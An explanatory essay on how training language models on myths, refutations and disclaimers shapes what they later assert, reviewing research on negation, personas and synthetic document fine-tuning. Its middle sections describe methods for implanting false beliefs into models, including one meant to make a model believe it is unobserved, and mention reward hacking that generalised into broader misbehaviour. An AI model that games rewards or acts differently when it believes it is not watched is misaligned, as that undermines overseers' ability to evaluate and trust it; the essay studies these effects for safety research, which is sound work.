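A refutation might read, "It is false that people use only 10 percent of their brains. Scans show activity throughout the brain." The table shows some of the predictions a model makes when it trains on this text, if each word is one token.

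| Text so far | Word to predict | What training makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| It is | false | A denial after this opening |
| It is false that people use only | 10 | The myth's figure after a denial |
| It is false that people use only 10 percent of their | brains | The rest of the myth after a denial |
| The whole first sentence | Scans | The explanation after the myth and its denial |

The training error, or loss, for a document is:

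L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, p is the probability the model assigned to it given the tokens before it, and the sum is over all tokens. A token with a probability of 2 percent adds 3.9 to the loss, while one with a probability of 95 percent adds 0.05. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

This formula has no term for truth. The word "false" counts once as a token to predict, and after that it is only part of the context. After "It is false that people use only", the model can lower the loss by giving "10" a high probability. That prediction is fine because the finished sentence is true. A model that gave a higher probability to "It is false that people use all of their brains" would be making a mistake. But the same training may also make "10" more likely after "People use only" on its own, where it completes the myth.

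Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, showed that training a model to predict a word has a different effect from only letting it read the word. They fine-tuned a small model, OLMo 1B, on facts about invented authors but left the authors' names out of the loss, so the model read the names but was never trained to predict them. It later used a name in 4 percent of its answers, compared with 34 percent for a copy trained on every word. It answered 21 percent of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28 percent for that copy and 3.5 percent for the model before fine-tuning.

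A developer could treat refutations the same way, excluding only the myth's words from the loss. The developer would need a reliable way to find those words. The resulting model might also avoid naming the myth, which would make it a poor debunker. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' model tended to write "he" or "she" even when the question contained the author's name.

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, added a penalty for giving certain words a high probability in negated sentences, such as "dog" in "A beagle is not a type of dog". With this penalty, the model BERT wrongly completed a negated prompt with the answer to the original prompt only 4 percent of the time. The penalty makes sense for the beagle sentence, which is false, but it would be a mistake in a refutation, where the myth's words complete a true sentence.

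### Where the denial stands

In "People do not use only 10 percent of their brains", two words separate "not" from the figure. A disclaimer at the top of an article may be hundreds of words away, and the sentence that states the myth can be identical to one a believer would write. A model can still use the disclaimer, because its computation at each position can draw on every earlier position. But the words right before the figure are the same with or without the disclaimer, so whatever the model learns from them also applies to articles without one.

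A denial that comes after the myth can't affect how the model predicts the myth. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that a position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. When a model trains on "People use only 10 percent of their brains. This is a myth", it therefore predicts the first sentence exactly as it would predict a sincere claim. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that people did slightly better with the myth first after a delay. The denial does teach the model to follow the claim with a denial, which should help when a user states the myth, but less when a user asks how much of the brain people use.

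### Why the myth may spread beyond the denial

In principle, a model could learn to produce the myth's words only after a denial or disclaimer, and its loss on the refutations would be just as low as if it had learned to produce them everywhere. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates why training may also make those words more likely when no denial or disclaimer comes first.

Let p be the probability that the model states the myth, and let its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), equal b + w·c, where c is 1 if the text contains a disclaimer and 0 otherwise. The weight w therefore affects only texts with a disclaimer, while b affects every text. At the start b is −4 and w is 0, so the model states the myth 1.8 percent of the time with or without a disclaimer.

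The model is now trained only on documents that carry a disclaimer and state the myth. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. Since c is always 1 in these documents, b and w have the same effect and rise by the same amount. A probability of 95 percent requires log-odds of 2.94, a total rise of 6.94, so each weight rises by 3.47. The log-odds without a disclaimer are now −0.53, so the model states the myth 37 percent of the time. If training continued until the probability with a disclaimer was 99 percent, the probability without one would reach 57 percent.

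The weights b = −4 and w = 6.94 would have fitted the training documents equally well, and the model would rarely have stated the myth without a disclaimer. But no document showed what to write when there was no disclaimer. Adding an equal number of plain documents that state the truth pushes b back down. The table compares this case with two others. In each case, training continues until the model states the myth 95 percent of the time with a disclaimer.

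| Situation | Rise in b | Rise in w | Probability of the myth without a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only documents with disclaimers | 3.47 | 3.47 | 37% |
| Equal number of plain, true documents added | about 1.5 | about 5.4 | about 8% |
| Disclaimer registers only weakly (c = 0.5) | 5.56 | 2.78 | 83% |
| Myth already likely after a disclaimer (w starts at 6) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3% |

The third row could represent a distant disclaimer that has little influence by the time the model reaches the myth. The fourth could represent a famous myth, which the model already predicts after words such as "it is false that". Real models have billions of weights and no single switch for disclaimers, so the percentages are not predictions about them. The toy model shows only that training changes whatever the two situations have in common, unless something in the data or the model already separates them.

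Experiments on real models show similar spreading. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues inserted 1,320 short texts into the training of language models, one at a time. One text said that people most often associate joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, the model also gave vermilion as a color for polluted water, sand and human skin. The effect was much weaker for prompts on unrelated themes, such as countries or jobs.

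Sun and colleagues could predict how much a key word would spread from the probability the model gave it in its text before training. Words with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 spread, and more likely words spread very little. These texts were not refutations, but the result suggests that another refutation of a famous myth should change a model very little, because the model already assigns the myth's words a high probability. A refutation of an obscure claim should change it more. Hassan and Barber's curve for human readers implies the same ranking, for a different reason.

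Models can also learn a behavior for one context without showing it much in others. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers in Spanish and in capital letters, each following the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English, often still in capitals. The researchers' explanation, which resembles the fourth row of the table, is that the instruction had already made Spanish likely, so training put little pressure on the model to use Spanish everywhere. In another test, a prompt naming an invented character limited the trained behavior in this way only after the model had learned how the character behaved.

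This favors specific denials over general disclaimers. "The following article is false" doesn't mention the article's 10 percent figure, so a model that has never seen the claim still has to learn the figure from the article.

Confining a behavior to one context does not always work, however. After Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with such an instruction, the prompt "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training, could still bring out broadly malicious answers. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), allows for this in a mathematical sketch in which training in one context changes a trait in every other context by an amount that depends on the context.

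Adding plain examples, as in the second row, seems to help in practice. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mixed in clean examples under neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negated versions of the original instruction. This narrowed the range of prompts that triggered the unwanted trait. *Believe It or Not* put a tag before each document asserting a false claim and added an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these steps, the models brought up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

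### How models process negation

A model can distinguish a myth from its denial only if it processes the two differently. About a quarter of English sentences contain negation (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025, *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*), but early language models often ignored it. BERT completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog".

*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3 and other models were often insensitive to negation. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which reviews this work, larger models did no better, or even worse, unless developers had fine-tuned them to follow instructions.

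*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens inside six openly available models. It used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked which of two answers each model preferred. The models chose correctly for 92 to 97 percent of the prompts without a negation but only 45 to 58 percent of those with one. Yet in at least 95 percent of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the model's preference towards the right answer, though not always far enough for the model to choose it.

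In two of the models, the researchers traced this shift through the layers, the successive stages of a model's computation. Early layers carry information about "not" to the word it negates. Middle layers then build a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas", for example, promotes "solid". The researchers found evidence of this in more than 80 percent of the prompts, but evidence that the model suppressed the negated idea in only about 30 percent.

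Some later layers work against this process by promoting words that usually accompany the negated one, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When Zhou and colleagues blocked these layers from using the earlier text, the models' best accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 percent. In OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in pretraining and then rose again, so these associations may have formed early, although the model also responded to negation early on. A refutation could strengthen the same kind of association between "brains" and "10 percent".

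More recent models also make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40 percent of the time. These questions are odd enough that a model may treat "not" as a slip, so the figures probably overstate how often models misread an ordinary denial.

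The open models that Yoon and colleagues tested repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. The researchers also examined the internals of four of these models, which mainly suppressed the original answer and promoted a favored alternative, such as "Paris". Errors occurred when the suppression was too weak.

This differs from Zhou and colleagues' finding that models mostly build a new representation of "not Y". The difference may come from the questions, since "not gas" leaves a few obvious alternatives while "not Madrid" leaves thousands. Like the people Mayo and colleagues tested, models may therefore have more trouble with "vaccines do not cause autism" than with a denial that has an obvious opposite.

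Some models represent a negation correctly but don't use it when they answer. Laubrock tested six base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later training that turns them into assistants, on negated statements about which country a city is in. In every base model, a simple classifier reading the internal activity could tell true statements from false ones without error. The models' own answers varied much more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 4.54 is the maximum, OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus scored −0.88, meaning Apertus tended to rank false statements above true ones. Later training raised these scores to 3.10 and 4.54. Two other base models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, already had perfect scores.

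Most of the refutations a model is trained on come during pretraining, before this repair. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, a classifier trained on plain statements about which country a city is in also got the negated versions backwards, labeling true ones false and false ones true, as if the models mainly tracked whether the city and country belonged together. Such a model might learn much the same thing from a myth and its refutation.

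*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) found that telling a model not to mention something can make it more likely to mention it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a concept the prompt told the model to suppress was easier to detect inside the model than one the prompt never mentioned, but harder to detect than one the prompt mentioned normally.

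All of these tests used negations in a prompt. A model that reads those negations correctly could still confuse the myth with its denial when training changes its weights.

### Learning which authors make which claims

Few web pages label their claims as true or false, but most contain clues about who wrote them. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models use these clues to group authors into "personas". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the BBC might belong to a truthful persona, and the conspiracy site InfoWars to an untruthful one. A model would then infer the kind of author from a prompt and continue the text accordingly.

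On this view, refutations should mostly be harmless. The people who write "it is a myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains" tend to be careful authors who make other true claims. Training on their text should teach a model that such authors mention the figure to reject it. A chatbot that answers like a careful author should then reject it too, but a prompt written like a conspiracy site might still bring out the myth.

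The view's prediction about disclaimers is less reassuring. An article written in a believer's style still looks like a believer's work with a disclaimer at the top, so the style and the disclaimer suggest different kinds of author. Experiments with disclaimers test which clue matters more, and experiments with source tags test whether models can learn how reliable a source is from an arbitrary label.

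Joshi and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for personas. First, they fine-tuned the model Alpaca on truthful answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions. It then answered more of the remaining questions truthfully, rising from 39 to 74 percent according to an automated judge and from 32 to 58 percent according to human graders. Training on untruthful answers lowered the automated score to 10 percent. The questions had no facts in common, so the model had apparently learned something general about how to answer.

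But the general lesson may have been partly specific to TruthfulQA, where many questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of misconceptions, truthful training produced no clear improvement (59 percent against 54), although untruthful training still lowered the score to 31 percent.

The second kind of evidence comes from small models trained on equations by invented authors. Each arithmetic symbol had a true and a false meaning. When some authors consistently used the true meanings and others the false ones, the model extended an author's habit to a symbol it had never seen that author use. It did not do this when no author was consistent. The researchers could also read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity, whichever author it was imitating. If large models work this way, training on refutations could leave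 the myth stored in the model and affect only when the model states it.

Keeping track of authors helps a model predict the next token only if false claims tend to appear together. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) looked for this clustering in news articles whose events annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. However, such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so the result shows that denials cluster, which is not quite the same as false claims clustering.

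Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small models on pairs of claims that were either both true or both random. The models memorized individual facts first and only later learned to separate true claims from false ones, which helped them predict the second claim. A model may therefore memorize the words of a claim that appears only rarely, or late in training, but learn little about who says them.

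Joshi and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that a small number of fact-checking pages might directly teach a model to separate truth from falsehood by labeling which claims are false. Refutations would then be one source of the model's ability to recognize myths.

Under the persona account, a model is least protected against myths that careful people believe. Many teachers, for example, accept the 10 percent claim. When otherwise reliable authors state a myth, the model can't use their style to identify it as false, so it has to learn that from the refutations themselves.

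## Training on documents labelled as false

Researchers have tested whether a disclaimer can stop models from learning a false claim by fine-tuning them on thousands of articles that present the claim as true but include a disclaimer that it is false. When the claim was plausible, the disclaimer made almost no difference, and the models endorsed the claim.

### How to implant a false claim

These experiments build on synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all present a chosen claim as true. Safety researchers use the method to study how a model behaves when it has a false belief. Sutradhar and Roger give the example of a model that wrongly believes it is not being evaluated, whose behavior could show how it acts when it believes it is unobserved.

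*Believe It or Not*, from October 2025, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available chat model from Meta. For each claim, the researchers started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. If the claim was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for example, the description could say whether a year on Earth would still be the same length. A language model then listed kinds of documents that might exist in this world, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total.

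The researchers mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict both. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights. They also sorted the claims by how plausible the model was likely to find them.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
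| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the end of the model's training text | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the end of the model's training text | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

Most of these claims are inventions, not myths that circulate widely, so the model had probably seen few refutations of them, if any.

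Models usually began to endorse a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with egregious claims. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the description, models still gave the false answer to direct questions but applied the claim much less often elsewhere.

### What counts as endorsing the claim

The simplest test was an open question. One set of documents claimed that professionals bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, and the researchers might ask a model trained on them about oven settings. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether the answer matched the false claim or the truth, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. They also checked whether the trained model applied the claim in tasks that did not mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment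 maintenance costs.

The researchers then challenged the model. In one test, they warned it in the prompt that its recent fine-tuning had included something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The model mostly kept its belief in the more plausible claims, but its belief in the egregious ones was fragile. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a passage that stated it.

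The researchers also trained a simple classifier to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. It classified most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter classifier, also trained on other implanted claims, identified most of the false ones, but it missed all five of the later events and three of the five earlier ones.

Other experiments suggest that training on false statements changes a model's answers more than its actions. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, and the models then gave the false answer to direct questions 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, the models based their choices on the false answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on synthetic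 documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the tone of a model's answers to closely related questions but not its behavior on practical tasks.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) as a way to help developers find flaws. This framing did not stop reward hacking from leading to wider misbehavior. However, the documents promoted a view of a practice, which may be harder to implant than a single fact.

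Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, had similar trouble with factual claims. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reports that models often recalled the implanted information when asked but ignored it during a task. Direct questions are therefore good for detecting whether training has changed a model's answers, but they can exaggerate how much it has changed the model's other behavior. The researchers made the information more prominent by leaving out the ordinary web pages and the tag that *Believe It or Not* had placed before each document.

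### What the disclaimers changed

*Believe It or Not* tested two main disclaimers, each placed at the top of every document. The short one described the text as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". The long one added a summary of the false world and identified which parts of it were false.

Both disclaimers weakened endorsement of the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous label, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. Disclaimers in training conversations also did no better, in either the user's question or the assistant's reply.

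The results for events after the model's pretraining cutoff are weak evidence that disclaimers fail. Most of the false versions were claims that a surprising event had not happened, and the original model already tended to treat them as believable. A high score after training therefore does not show that the model came to believe them because of the labelled documents. The subtle claims and the false versions of earlier events are a better test, because they contradict things the model had learned in pretraining.

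The models could interpret the disclaimers. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified them as false. The researchers conclude that, during training, a model either does not use this ability or uses it and learns the content anyway.

The training objective helps to explain this. The model can usually predict the next word of a document without the disclaimer, even though it could hardly judge whether the document is trustworthy without one. A general disclaimer gives the model little help in predicting the article's claims. But predictability is not the whole explanation, because the long disclaimer summarized the claim, which should have made the article easier to predict, and it still failed for plausible claims.

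Egregious claims may be different because they contradict so much of what the model has already learned. A model that confines inverse cube gravity to the labelled articles can keep the rest of its physics, whereas accepting a new property of Roman concrete everywhere would conflict with less of what it has learned. Consistent with this, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions accounted for almost 60 percent of the variation in how well training instilled the 24 claims on most tests.

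This need not conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that improbable words spread more widely after training. They looked for single words appearing in related sentences, whereas *Believe It or Not* tested whether whole claims could compete with the truth. An improbable word could appear in many sentences without changing the model's answer to a direct question.

The wording of a label might also matter. In some informal fine-tuning tests in 2026, a plain statement that a document was false had little effect on endorsement of its claim. Endorsement fell significantly with labels of about the same length that attributed the document to a known fiction author or cited a credible expert who called the claim false. One possible reason is that web text contains plenty of fiction under novelists' names and plenty of experts disputing claims, but few articles that open with a statement that they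 are false.

These tests used only one claim, so the models might have learned to reject that claim without learning to heed labels in general. The experimenter later agreed that this and differences in phrasing largely explained the results. Mentioning athletics or medals, the subject of the claim, seemed to make a significant difference. The tests are therefore poor evidence that authors or experts matter. They fit better with the idea that a label should name what it denies, but the long disclaimer in *Believe It or Not* did this and still failed for plausible claims.

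### Instructions to pretend

One kind of label did work. The researchers trained a model on conversations that opened with a system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message. The prompt described the false world, called it false, and told the model to "pretend as if these facts are true during your conversation with the user". The model's replies in these conversations then treated the claims as true. After training, the researchers removed the system prompt and asked their usual questions, and the model did not endorse the claims, even the plausible ones.

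The conversation format alone cannot explain this, since ordinary disclaimers in conversations had failed for plausible claims. The instruction alone was not enough either. When the researchers put it above documents, it stopped the model from endorsing egregious claims. It also substantially lowered scores on a test in which the model read descriptions of both worlds and chose the more likely one, but it did not fully protect against plausible claims.

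A chat model can already play characters who say false things. The researchers suggest that the instruction to pretend puts the model in such a role, so training may change how it plays the role and leave its ordinary, truthful answers alone. A disclaimer describes the text as false but does not give the model a different role in which to produce it.

A simpler possibility is that training had little left to change, as in the toy model. In another experiment, the researchers gave the original model a description of the false world and told it to pretend that the description was true. Its answers to open questions already fitted the false world without any training.

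The two explanations make different predictions. If the model had little left to learn, its training error on the replies should be low from the start under the instruction to pretend, and higher under a disclaimer. If training developed a role, the trained model should give more of the false world's details than the original model when both receive a brief instruction to pretend that omits those details.

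A more demanding test would also leave the description of the false world out of the training prompt, so the model would have to learn the claim from the replies. If the model ties what it learns to the role, its ordinary answers should stay truthful. If the prompt worked only by making the replies predictable, the claim should now appear in those answers.

Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, can also spread a claim beyond the context in which the model learned it. Sutradhar and Roger placed a tag stating a false fact above each training document and compared three learning rates. With the tag present, the model came to endorse the fact equally often at all three rates within 64 steps. Without the tag, endorsement stayed at its original level at the lowest rate but rose at rates two and four times as high. The tag stated the fact without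 calling it false, so the experiment did not test disclaimers.

### Editing the gradient instead of the text

If a label in the text has little effect, a developer could instead try to change how the model learns from the text. Penman (2026) built a module that does this in *Epistemic Goggles* and tested it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba.

The two long tests each used about 10,000 documents. One set was about the false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the other was about an invented dentist in Portland. Penman mixed the documents with an equal amount of unrelated text and trained the model for 656 steps. The short tests covered 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. Each subject had one paragraph and five paraphrases of it, and Penman trained a separate copy of the model on each subject for 20 steps.

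For comparison, he trained models without the module, both on the plain documents and on documents with emphatic disclaimers before and after the text. The table gives the percentage of answers that coherently treated the claim as false.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain documents | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents with disclaimers | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
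| Plain documents, module for "fictional" | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |
| Plain documents, module for "planted as a test" | 99 | 90 | 93 | 98 |

With disclaimers, an average of 9 percent of answers treated the claims as false, compared with 15 percent without them. This difference comes from the dentist, and the 30 percent figure for the plain documents is very uncertain (plus or minus 20 points). Disclaimers made little or no difference on the other three tests. The two versions of the module averaged 88 and 95 percent, which together give roughly the 91 percent that Penman reports as the main result.

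The Sheeran result is harder to reconcile with *Believe It or Not*, where disclaimers did weaken belief in egregious claims. The claim that a pop star won an Olympic sprint seems egregious, but disclaimers didn't change how often the model rejected it. That model, Qwen3-8B, has about a ninth as many weights as the Llama 3.3 70B used in *Believe It or Not* and may have learned less about the race. The documents and questions also differed, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

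#### How the module works

LoRA adds two narrow matrices, A and B, to each of the large weight matrices that it adjusts. If the original matrix is W, the layer turns an input x into Wx + BAx. W stays fixed, and training changes only A and B. At each step, the training procedure computes a gradient g, which indicates how to change A and B to make the document more probable. The module adds a correction r, so the update becomes:

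new (A, B) = optimizer step from old (A, B), using g + r

The module computes r using a small neural network for each pair of matrices. For each token in the document, this network takes the pair's input and current output, along with the gradient coming back from later layers, and calculates a correction. It then averages the corrections over the document. The document has no disclaimer, so any information that it is fictional comes from r. After training, the developer removes the module and keeps an ordinary fine-tuned model.

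The networks must first learn which corrections to make. Penman used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, giving it a passage, the corresponding real fact and a note that the passage was fictional. He then asked it questions and stored the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens in its answers. One answer identified Crysolene-7 as a fictional polymer and named its discoverer, who was also fictional.

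Penman then trained a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the documents through the module. The student never saw the note. He compared the student's probabilities with the teacher's on questions about the claim, and with the original model's on unrelated questions. The module's own training error was the sum of these two differences:

L = difference from the teacher on the claim + difference from the original model elsewhere

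The first term rewards corrections that make the student call the content fictional, and the second penalizes corrections that change anything else. Computing how the module affected a whole training run would have taken too much memory, so Penman replayed three-step stretches and adjusted the module to reduce the error at the end of each. He repeated this for about 4,000 synthetic subjects and for four larger collections of documents, excluding those on Sheeran and the dentist.

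#### What the module costs and where it fails

Training one module took about 190 hours of computing time on high-end graphics processors. Each module works for a single base model, LoRA setup and label, so a developer who wanted to mark some documents as fictional and others as outdated would need two modules. Penman tested the method only with LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model.

The module was also sensitive to how it was trained. A version trained only on short runs made the model collapse during a long run, and the model's TruthfulQA score fell to 12 percent, compared with 70 percent for the original model. The final version kept the score at 70 percent. Its largest change to the LoRA weights was still about 12 times as large as in ordinary training, though capping that change did no visible harm.

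Penman warns that the module does not impose its label when the learning rate is lower than the one used to train it. Yet the module worked in the long tests, which used a tenth of the learning rate of the short ones, possibly because the longer training made up for the smaller updates.

A simpler method did as well on the two long tests. Penman trained the student on the documents and the teacher's answers at the same time, without the module. This student rejected 95 percent of the Sheeran claims and all of the dentist claims. But this method needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject, whereas a finished module works on documents it has never processed.

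The module's success suggests that Qwen3-8B can learn the content of these documents as fiction, but that ordinary training on disclaimers does not teach it to do so. The score is weaker evidence of what the model internally treats as true, because Penman had trained the module to produce the kind of answer he then counted. One version marked the documents as a test planted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The resulting models mentioned this origin in 79 percent of their rejections about the dentist and 10 percent of those about Sheeran, but never in answers to neutral questions, so they had apparently not just learned to recite the label.

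The module does not detect falsehoods, so the developer must already know which documents to apply it to. It would also handle refutations poorly, because applying it to a whole page about the brain myth would presumably teach the model that both the 10 percent figure and the correct fact are fictional.

### How far this applies to refutations

Training on an article with a disclaimer differs from training on a refutation because the model learns to predict different text. In *Believe It or Not*, the short disclaimer took up about 4 percent of a typical document, and the rest supported the claim. A refutation mostly argues against the myth and often gives the correct fact.

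This also affects whether to call the result a backfire. For the subtle claims, the model endorsed the claim more after training on labelled documents than if it had never seen them. If a correction had this effect on people, it would have backfired. But few people would call an article a correction if it defended the claim after one opening sentence labelling the article false, and its readers might well believe the claim too.

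The training data was also extremely repetitive. Half of the documents were about a single claim, and all of those had the same kind of label and the same conclusion. A few hundred refutations of an obscure claim, scattered through pretraining, would be well below the 2,000 to 10,000 documents that the researchers usually needed, even when every document argued for the claim. A famous myth may appear often enough to pass that threshold, but the same text collection will usually contain many pages that state the truth without mentioning the myth. In these experiments, by contrast, few of the web pages would have discussed methane in Roman concrete.

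Finally, most of these models had learned to act as assistants before they were trained on the documents, and training a model to predict documents again at that stage can damage it. Apollo Research found that 2 to 10 percent of responses from one model, gpt-oss-120b, ended in random tokens or text resembling web pages. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Some of the endorsement of false claims in these experiments could therefore reflect this general decline rather than a failure to take the label into account.

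During pretraining, a disclaimer could be more or less effective depending on when the labelled article appears. Early on, a model handles negation poorly and has learned few facts that would contradict a false article. By the end, it can interpret the disclaimer and has probably been trained on the correct facts many times.

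## Training on false claims paired with corrections

In the disclaimer experiments, most of the text that a model learned to predict supported the false claim. Several researchers have reversed this by giving the model a false claim, as a user might, and training it to reply with a correction. Models trained this way reject many more false claims. It is less clear whether they have become better at recognizing false claims or just more likely to reject any claim.

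### Small doses of false claims

Raza and colleagues call their method "model immunization", by analogy with vaccines that expose the body to a weakened germ. For the 2026 version of their paper, they paired fact-checked false claims with corrections and mixed these pairs with truthful data, so that the pairs made up 5 percent of the training text. They then fine-tuned four chat models on the mixture and tested them on TruthfulQA and on false claims held out of training.

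| Model | TruthfulQA, before (%) | TruthfulQA, after (%) | False claims rejected, before (%) | False claims rejected, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 38.2 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.1 | 48.3 | 43.0 | 74.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3 | 55.8 | 47.5 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 40.1 | 52.5 | 45.8 | 76.0 |

They also varied the dose for Mistral 7B and measured its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

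| Share of false claims | TruthfulQA (%) | False claims rejected (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 42.3 | 47.5 | 58.4 |
| 2% | 47.8 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| 5% | 55.8 | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| 10% | 57.2 | 83.5 | 57.1 |
| 20% | 56.8 | 85.0 | 55.2 |

At doses above 10 percent, the model rejected only slightly more false claims and its MMLU score fell noticeably, which supports the 5 to 10 percent dose that Raza and colleagues propose.

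The original model in the first row had no extra training, so it is not a proper control, and the improvement from 0 to 2 percent includes any effect of the truthful data. The other models are easier to compare because they all trained on a mixture. Rejection rose by another 20.5 points between the 2 and 20 percent doses. The truthful data are unlikely to explain that rise, so the claims and corrections probably had an effect of their own.

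The benefit also extended to other subjects. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2 percent of false health claims, 68.5 percent of false science claims and 61.8 percent of false political claims. The last two figures are well above the original models' average of 45.8 percent on the main test, although science and political claims may have been easier or harder to reject even before training.

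### What the models had to predict

Raza and colleagues described the training format in the first version of their paper, which reported a pilot with GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. They trained it to produce a refutation of each of 500 false statements. Correct or safe answers to misleading questions rose from about 60 to 78 percent. When they asked whether COVID-19 vaccines implant microchips, the original model's answer was that some people worry about this but that evidence is limited. The trained model's answer was no, that this is a debunked conspiracy theory.

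In this kind of fine-tuning, developers usually compute the training error only on the reply. If Raza and colleagues did the same, their models received each false claim as input but weren't trained to predict it. Pretraining on a refutation also trains a model to predict the myth's words, and Wang and colleagues' experiment with authors' names suggests that this makes the model much more likely to produce them. The good results with paired corrections therefore don't show that ordinary refutations in pretraining are harmless.

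The results also don't show whether the false claims were necessary. Raza and colleagues do not report a control model trained on the correct facts without the myths, though every study in Schroeder and Kucera's meta-analysis of refutation texts for people had such a control. A model trained only on the facts might learn to answer "What do COVID-19 vaccines contain?" with a list of ingredients. If it rejected the microchip claim as often as the model trained on both, the facts would be enough, and developers could leave the myths out.

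The results also do not test whether a model trained on labelled falsehoods is less likely to repeat them than one that has never seen them, because the original models' pretraining data probably contained many of these falsehoods. The pilot's examples included the beliefs that the Great Wall of China is visible from space and that lightning never strikes the same place twice, both of which are widespread on the web.

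### Knowledge or a habit of rejecting claims

Memorized corrections cannot account for most of the improvement, because the test claims did not appear in training. Training on health claims probably did not teach a model which political claims are false. The models must have learned something more general, and there are at least three possibilities.

Training on false claims paired with corrections may have made the models more likely to use knowledge they already had. It may instead have taught them to recognize how misinformation is written, which is the explanation Raza and colleagues favor. They list features such as vague attribution ("some experts believe"), invented citations and emotional language. A third possibility is that the models became more likely to reject any claim, true or false.

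Every claim in the rejection test was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. The test therefore cannot show whether a model learned to tell true claims from false ones, to reject claims in general, or to reject the style of misinformation. Including true claims would help. Suppose two models each reject 76 of 100 false claims, but one also rejects 5 of 100 true claims and the other rejects 60. The first has learned to tell true claims from false ones, while the second has mostly learned to reject claims. Some of the true claims could be written in the style of misinformation, since a model that relies on style should wrongly reject them.

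The other two tests are not much help. MMLU mostly measures whether a model can pick the right answer from a list, and a model that wrongly contradicts users could still do that. On TruthfulQA, "no" is often the correct answer, and Joshi and colleagues' gains on it did not clearly carry over to other misconceptions. Raza and colleagues warn that a model could start rejecting true statements that resemble its false training examples, and they keep the amount of false training data small partly for this reason.

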